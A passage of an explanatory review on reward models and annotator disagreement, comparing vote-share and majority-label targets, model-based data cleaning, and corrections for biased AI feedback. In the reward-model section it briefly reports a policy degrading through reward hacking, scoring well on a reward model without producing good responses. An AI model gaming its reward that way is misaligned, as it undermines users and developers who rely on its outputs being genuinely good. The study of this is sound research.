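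This seems to conflict with Kohli's results, where the model did learn from vote shares which items people dispute. The number of votes may explain the difference, since Kohli had 100 per item and Bisharat and colleagues had five. Another possible reason is that about three quarters of the Instagram comments counted as contested, which left little contrast to learn from. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, reports a similarly weak signal. Models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, scoring 0.01 to 0.08 higher on this measure than a simple method based on word frequencies. On HateXplain, likewise, training on vote shares mainly made the classifier less confident when it was wrong.

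### Results for men and women

The irony dataset records each annotator's gender, so Bisharat and colleagues could compare the models' predictions with men's and women's votes separately. The men's majority answer differed from the women's on 26% of items, although some differences would arise by chance even if both groups judged alike.

| Squared error | Men's votes | Women's votes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
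| trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| recalibrated | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.039 |

Error fell for both men and women, mostly because of recalibration, but the gap between them didn't narrow. A shared model gives one prediction per item, so it can't match both groups where they differ. Women's votes may have been more spread out or fewer per item, which would raise the error of even a perfect model, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of unfairness.

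### Vote shares in reward models

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares vote shares with majority labels as training targets for Bradley–Terry reward models with 3 billion parameters. It tests the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark built from people's preferences between chatbot responses.

| Training data | Target | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P squared error |
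|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| HelpSteer3 | majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |

With MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench, but vote shares did better on PPE-P. A developer who checked only one of these benchmarks could therefore conclude that majority labels had cleaned the data or that they had damaged it. With HelpSteer3, vote shares did better on both benchmarks.

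As expected, vote shares produced smaller reward margins than majority labels. This made little difference when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy trained against the majority-label model soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, where a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good. The policy trained against the vote-share model held up better. This gives even developers who don't care about minority judgments a practical reason to keep the split, although the policies were judged by another reward model rather than by people.

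A smaller margin can mean that people are divided or that the two responses are about equally good. Reward models that predict a spread of scores, like those Zhang and colleagues tested, could distinguish the two cases. But Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone can't determine the scale of the average scores or the spreads, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They therefore used another reward model or a language model to add rough quality labels (in effect good, normal or bad) to individual responses.

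With added labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reward model trained on MultiPref rose to 80.4% on RewardBench but scored 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the ordinary vote-share model. The RewardBench improvement may come more from DeepSeek's quality ratings than from a better account of disagreement. The spread also now depends partly on those ratings.

### Five ways of combining ratings

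In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how handling raters' disagreement differently changes what a chatbot writes. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 responses received about three toxicity ratings on a five-point scale, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses. The researchers combined the ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' output.

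| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| every rating | −0.242 |
| average rating | −0.229 |
| majority rating | −0.158 |
| one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the amount of training data also changed. Keeping every rating produced 5,475 training examples, while the other methods produced at most one per response, and requiring full agreement left about 260.

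The averaged ratings are more informative, since they did nearly as well as the full set with a third as many examples. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, because ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. It does reduce chance variation and keep some of the strength of people's views, which a majority vote can lose. The results therefore fit the statistical argument for less noisy targets at least as well as the researchers' explanation.

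The choice of raters mattered too, though less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences show that a group's judgments can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show which model served its own group better. Black and conservative participants were more likely to call responses emotionally aware, so their standards differed from those of White and liberal participants, but GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to everyone. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so each model's training data still combined conflicting views.

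### Synthetic judgments

When a dataset has only one vote per pair, a developer could ask a language model to estimate the split. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, sampled ten judgments per pair from Llama-3 70B, with some randomness to imitate a group of annotators. If $k$ of the ten favour A, they compute

$$m=\frac{|k-5|}{5},$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. They then train the reward model on the human label with the loss $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss demands a wider margin on pairs where the synthetic judges agree.

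To test the method, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On pairs where the prompt had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the new reward model's predictions and these estimates was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for an existing reward model. On pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation was 0.80 for both models. In one example, the existing model gave "fall" an 85% chance of beating "summer" as the best season, and the new model gave it 62%.

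The improvement is small for 106 pairs, and it may not come from the synthetic judgments. The researchers downloaded the baseline reward model, so the two models may also differ in other training details. The loss itself pushes the model toward more confident predictions. If people split seven to three and the synthetic judges match them exactly, $m$ is 0.4 and the best margin corresponds to 74% support for A, whereas the ordinary loss would give 70%.

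The absolute value in the formula also has the odd effect of giving extra weight to a human label that most of the synthetic judges reject, whether that label is a mistake or a minority judgment. If the one human vote went to A and nine of the ten synthetic judges chose B, $m$ is 0.8, and the loss pushes harder towards A than it would without the synthetic votes.

The training data uses ten answers from Llama-3, which mainly reflect how unsure one model is, and the test uses three people's guesses about what others would prefer. Neither contains an observed split between annotators. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate varied human preferences, and that their method doesn't settle how to represent minority views fairly.

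### Z-Reward's score distributions

*Z-Reward* uses a distribution of scores for each generated image because people judge the same image differently, and a single number describes their judgments less well. Its teacher, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning about an image and then gives a probability to each possible score. The student, with 9 billion parameters, learns to output the same probabilities without the reasoning, which cuts the output from about 750 tokens (pieces of text) to one.

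The main test measures how often a model ranks two images for the same prompt in the same order as people do.

| Model | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| 27B teacher | 89.6% |
| 9B student, distilled from the teacher's distributions | 88.6% |
| 9B model trained with the teacher's method on human scores | 84.0% |
| 9B model distilled from the teacher's reasoning | 83.1% |
| 9B model with ordinary training on human scores | 74.6% |

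The student nearly matched a teacher three times its size and beat a same-sized model trained on human scores with the teacher's method. But the distributions it copied don't record how people disagreed, because each training image usually had only one human score. The paper describes these distributions as the teacher's uncertainty over neighbouring scores, not as an observed distribution of annotators' judgments.

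A model can sometimes learn how annotators split even when each image has only one score, if different people score similar images. Z-Reward's annotation process makes this harder. Annotators followed a detailed guide with 15 to 20 example images for each score level, and the developers kept only data from annotators whose audited accuracy passed a threshold. The threshold probably removes many mistakes, but it could also exclude people whose taste differs from the auditors'.

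The training and testing methods also favour the average. Part of the teacher's reward depends only on how close its average score is to the human one, and in use the student outputs only its average. An image that divides people could therefore get the same score as one that everyone finds mediocre. Each test image had several human scores, but the researchers dropped the highest and lowest before combining them. If four people give an image 4 and one gives it 2, only 4s remain. The researchers also left out pairs whose combined scores were tied, some of which may have divided people evenly.

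The researchers then used the student to train an image generator. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, the share of prompts where annotators preferred the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share where they preferred the old one. Annotators could still have preferred the old image on as many as 29% of the prompts.

### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

A model's probability of 0.7 can mean that 70% of people would prefer response A. It can also mean that everyone would prefer the same response, with a 70% chance that it is A. A developer who checks the model against one vote per pair can't tell these two cases apart.

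| | People agree, teacher unsure | People split 70–30 on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| votes for A | 70% | 70% |
| two annotators give the same answer on a pair | 100% | 58% |
| teacher's squared error against the vote share | 0.21 | 0 |

The teacher is perfectly calibrated in both columns, but its soft target reflects a minority's preferences only in the second. In the first column, a better teacher would predict nearly 0 or 1 on each pair without erasing anyone's preferences. Predictions that extreme in the second column would erase the preferences of 30% of people.

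Votes from two different annotators on each pair can distinguish these extremes, but they can't separate mistakes from convictions. Z-Reward's test images had several scores each, so the researchers could have compared the student's distributions with the annotators', but they report only a comparison of the student's average scores with the combined human scores.

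## Preference data labelled or filtered by language models

The developers of Z-Reward started from human scores, but in much of current practice nobody looks at most of the pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that developers increasingly replace or supplement human labels with those of a language model, as Zhou and colleagues did in RM-Distiller. If no person has judged a pair, the data contain no human disagreement about it for a student model to keep or lose.

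Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in 2022, is an early and influential example. A language model compared two responses against a written principle, and the probabilities it gave them became soft targets for harmlessness. When the model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Because of this limit, a target of 60% didn't mean that 40% of people would disagree.

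### How Skywork-Reward-V2 cleans its data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest practical case for cleaning in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, including all those that people had originally labelled. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities a user would want. The models also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators used these notes to label some of the pairs. They could check facts and code with search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final judgment themselves. The researchers call the results "gold" labels.

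The researchers then repeated these steps eight times. They trained a reward model, tested it against the gold labels, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each pair it got wrong. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples in the prompt. Each model answered more than once, and the researchers merged all the answers into one label per pair.

Disagreement can disappear at several points in this process. The team discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, and prioritized pairs that looked objective and uncontroversial. When the language models disagreed with one another, only the winning answer went into the data.

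The second stage used no human annotators. Two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on gold labels, checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair stayed in the data if its existing label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the other reward model or the language models. For an experimental version, the researchers also trained on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, after swapping the winner and the loser.

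Like the agreement filter that Zhou and colleagues used, this one would make divided pairs look unanimous if the gold reward model always favoured the majority's choice. However, the researchers had put all the human-labelled pairs in the first stage, so the labels overruled in the second stage weren't human ones. Any considered human votes that the cleaning reversed must have come from the first stage.

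### What the cleaning achieved

Liu and colleagues tracked the average benchmark score on an early version of the data, cleaned with and without guidance from human labels.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| no cleaning | 72.2 |
| cleaning by models alone | 74.2 |
| cleaning by models alone, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 |
| cleaning with human guidance | 79.0 |
| cleaning with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 83.0 |

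Using models alone produced only about a fifth of the full gain. The best finished reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, or 88.6 with the reversed pairs. The best earlier open reward model was almost nine times as large and averaged 73.8.

How the annotators worked also mattered. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving them the notes on each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots, raised it by 3.2. Checking facts removes mistakes, but a guideline that specifies which qualities to look for can also replace annotators' own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences".

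The best evidence that the cleaning mostly removed errors is a human check of samples of the second-stage pairs. Judges agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. If the reversed labels had mostly been minority judgments on pairs that split seven to three, the judges would have agreed with the reversal only about 70% of the time. Some could still have been minority judgments, since the rate would also be 92% if about 27% of the reversals were on such pairs and the rest corrected clear mistakes. If the judges followed the same guidelines as the gold annotators, their agreement would also partly reflect shared instructions.

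### What the benchmarks count as correct

Most of the seven benchmarks designate a right answer for each item. Some use mathematics and coding problems with checkable solutions, and one uses responses that differ by a small planted error. Another relies on GPT-4's ratings, which people verified. Few careful people would defend a wrong solution, so higher scores on such items are good evidence of fewer errors but weak evidence about matters of taste.

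PPE Preference is more relevant here because it uses 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The best Skywork model matched 77.3% of these choices, or 79.8% with the reversed pairs, compared with 64.2% for the earlier open model. So the cleaned data helped predict what people choose.

If each of those labels is one person's vote, a reward model that doesn't know who is voting can't, on average, be right more often than the majority's share of the vote. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the average minority on these pairs is no larger than about 20%, provided that the test votes didn't leak into the training data, which the researchers took steps to prevent. A minority of that size could still include many considered votes.

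### Mixing opposite preferences

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. They give no figures and describe the finding as under-studied. A plausible explanation is that the opposite preferences cancel out, leaving only the preferences that annotators share. For example, if half the annotators want frank answers, half want cautious ones, and everyone slightly prefers bullet points, only formatting still predicts which answer wins.

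This is a better argument for cleaning than the claim that contradictory labels teach something false. If the developer deletes the votes for caution, the reward model will learn something about substance, but only one side's idea of a good answer. Liu and colleagues also found that they could avoid such conflicts by writing down the preference behind each pair. A developer could use these descriptions to remove one side's votes, or could instead include the descriptions in the reward model's input so that it learns both preferences.

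### Human labels for the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use human annotators more sparingly. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. They trust the labels at the top of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the reward model scores the other response much higher, they reverse the label without human review. Human annotators start with the pairs just above the reversed ones, and the corrected data go into the next round of training.

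The method matched full human annotation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using only 6% to 7% as many human labels. Language models trained on the resulting data did better on downstream tasks than models trained on all the human labels.

Xu and colleagues assume one true reward function and count a label as correct if it matches the human label in the dataset. The full set of human labels is perfect by that standard, so closer agreement with it can't explain why the replacement labels did better. The new labels may have corrected mistakes or sided with the majority more consistently. If people preferred A to B by seven to three on every pair, the language model always chose A, and human annotators supplied at most 7% of the labels, then at most about 2% of all labels would go to B, instead of 30%.

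### Giving less weight to unusual votes

A developer can also keep the human labels but trust some of them less. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) do this with a method meant to serve minorities. They trained separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, on people's ratings of chatbot responses. They used a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, as a reference.

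The method has two parts. A filter drops the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the local annotator, which leaves the country's more distinctive preferences. Each remaining pair then gets a weight of

$$W=\min\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\;1\right),$$

where both scores come from the global model and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta=1$, a vote for a response that the global model gives a 30% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.43. If the global model gives the response only a 5% chance, the weight is 0.05.

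Oh and colleagues say they don't assume the global model is correct. They justify the weights as a way to stop a country's model from adopting extreme or harmful views, and on the statistical grounds that votes further from the global model are more likely to be errors.

The statistical argument works for people with mainstream tastes. Suppose the global model gives B a 5% chance, 5% of a group prefer B, and 5% of votes are mistakes. Half of the group's votes for B are then mistakes. But if a small group with the same error rate gives B 90% of its votes, only about three in a thousand of those votes are mistakes, yet each vote still gets the same weight of 0.05.

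The weights can even change the winner. Without the filter, the group's votes for A keep their full weight, so the fitted odds for B are the group's odds multiplied by the global model's odds:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.47.$$

This corresponds to 32% support for B in a reward model intended for a group that prefers B nine to one. B would win only if the group's preference for B were stronger than the global model's preference for A. The filter has the opposite effect because it removes the group's votes for A, leaving only votes for B on the pair and nothing to limit the margin.

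The results show both effects. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of the two reward models tested.

| Training on a country's votes | All pairs | Pairs where the global model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| none (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| ordinary | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
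| filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The weights alone lowered accuracy on distinctive pairs by a third and didn't improve the overall result. Combining them with the filter did better than ordinary training on both measures. Tuning then added 0.7 points overall but lowered accuracy on the distinctive pairs by almost 12 points. Oh and colleagues don't count that drop as a loss, because they regard very high accuracy on these pairs as a possible sign of bias. Whether the drop is a loss depends on how many of the votes on these pairs are errors, which asking the same people again would help to establish.

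### Whether language models reproduce human splits

If language models could predict how people would split, a developer could use them as annotators without losing the minority's share. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label in tasks covering hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2.

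They scored the estimates in two ways. The first is the correlation between the variance implied by the model's estimate, $p(1-p)$, and the variance of the human votes, which measures whether a model can identify the disputed items. The second is the average gap between the estimated share and the real one.

On HelpSteer2, the correlation averaged between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the type of model and prompt, and never exceeded 0.23. It was higher for hate speech, at 0.36 to 0.42. On the most disputed chatbot pairs, the estimates were off by an average of 20 to 29 percentage points. That is poor, because a model that always answered 50% would be off by only 10 points when two of five annotators disagree with the rest.

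Two small models trained on vote shares were off by 9 and 11 points on these pairs, but they may have learned little more than to predict shares close to 50%. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, their correlation with human variance was almost zero.

Step-by-step reasoning generally helped ordinary chat models, but models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse on disputed items, beating their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. In the examples that Ni and colleagues read, these models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way. The models are almost two years old, and newer ones may do better.

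How the model was asked made an even larger difference. In over 90% of comparisons, asking directly for the share of annotators gave a smaller gap than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was better at predicting the majority's label. Repeated sampling may therefore be better suited to labelling pairs, as Liu and colleagues used it, than to imitating a group of annotators, as Padmakumar and colleagues used it.

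Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report a more encouraging result: language models disagree more often on texts that divide human coders. The three researchers and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, all using the same written rules. In the studies where the human coders agreed more, two randomly chosen models gave different answers about 8% of the time on texts that the humans had classified unanimously, and 25% of the time on texts that had divided them. The other studies showed nearly the same pattern.

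Much of this shared disagreement seems to come from unclear rules. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the humans and most of the recent models also rose. Vague wording confuses both models and people, but a difference in taste may not show in the text. This could be why models find disputed items more easily in political texts than in chatbot preferences.

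The two studies are compatible because a model can identify which items people disagree on and still misjudge how many people take each side. Suppose a language model makes these estimates for three pairs.

| | People who prefer A | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| first pair | 95% | 99% |
| second pair | 70% | 90% |
| third pair | 40% | 80% |

The model ranks the pairs correctly from least to most disputed, and its variance has a correlation of 0.94 with the human variance. But its estimates are off by 21 points on average, and it gets the majority's choice wrong on the third pair. This kind of mistake could easily come from a bias that language models share, such as their tendency to favour longer answers, and length is a common reason for people to disagree.

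Language models may be more useful for deciding where to collect human votes than for replacing them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree. For preference data, a developer would need several votes on each pair of responses where models disagree, because a single vote would only replace the model's answer with one person's.

### Correcting a teacher with a small human sample

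Statistical methods can remove some of a teacher's bias without human labels for every pair. Xia and colleagues have a language model label a large dataset, and have both people and the model label a small one. They measure how much the training loss on the small dataset differs between the model's labels and the human ones, then subtract that difference from the loss on the large dataset.

Suppose a language model chooses A on 90% of a large group of similar pairs. On a sample of such pairs that people have also labelled, the model again chooses A 90% of the time, but people choose it only 70%. Subtracting the 20-point difference lowers the average target for the large group to 70%. This restores the minority's share of the average, but the correction uses pooled human labels, so it can't show who disagreed. If the human sample contains only majority labels, the method will correct towards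 the majority.

The researchers simulated a faulty language model by flipping 40% of the labels at random and then restoring the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a test on writing positive film reviews, a policy trained with the correction beat the starting model 93.3% of the time. Training on the mixed labels without the correction gave 83.9%, and training on all the original labels gave 96.1%. The "human" labels in this test were GPT-4o-mini's choices. The flipped labels were also random noise, whereas a real language model's errors may consistently go against the same people.

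A small human sample makes the correction itself unreliable. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it and accept some of the teacher's bias in exchange for lower variance. When the teacher has labelled far more data than people have, the best weight for the human correction is approximately

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

Here $B$ is the teacher's average bias, measured by its effect on training, $n$ is the number of human labels in each training batch, and $S$ is the variance in the human labels' effect that the teacher's labels don't explain. The weight exceeds one half when $B^2 > S/n$, which resembles the earlier condition for preferring the average of $n$ votes to a teacher's target. With $B=0.05$ and $S=1$, the weight is 0.2 for a batch with 100 human labels, which leaves four-fifths of the bias in place. With 10,000 human labels, it is 0.96.

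This tradeoff is sensible when the aim is low average error, but $B$ is an average over all the data. A teacher that overrides a minority on only a few kinds of question can have a small average bias. Frankel and colleagues' formula would then leave most of that bias uncorrected unless the developer had a great many human labels.
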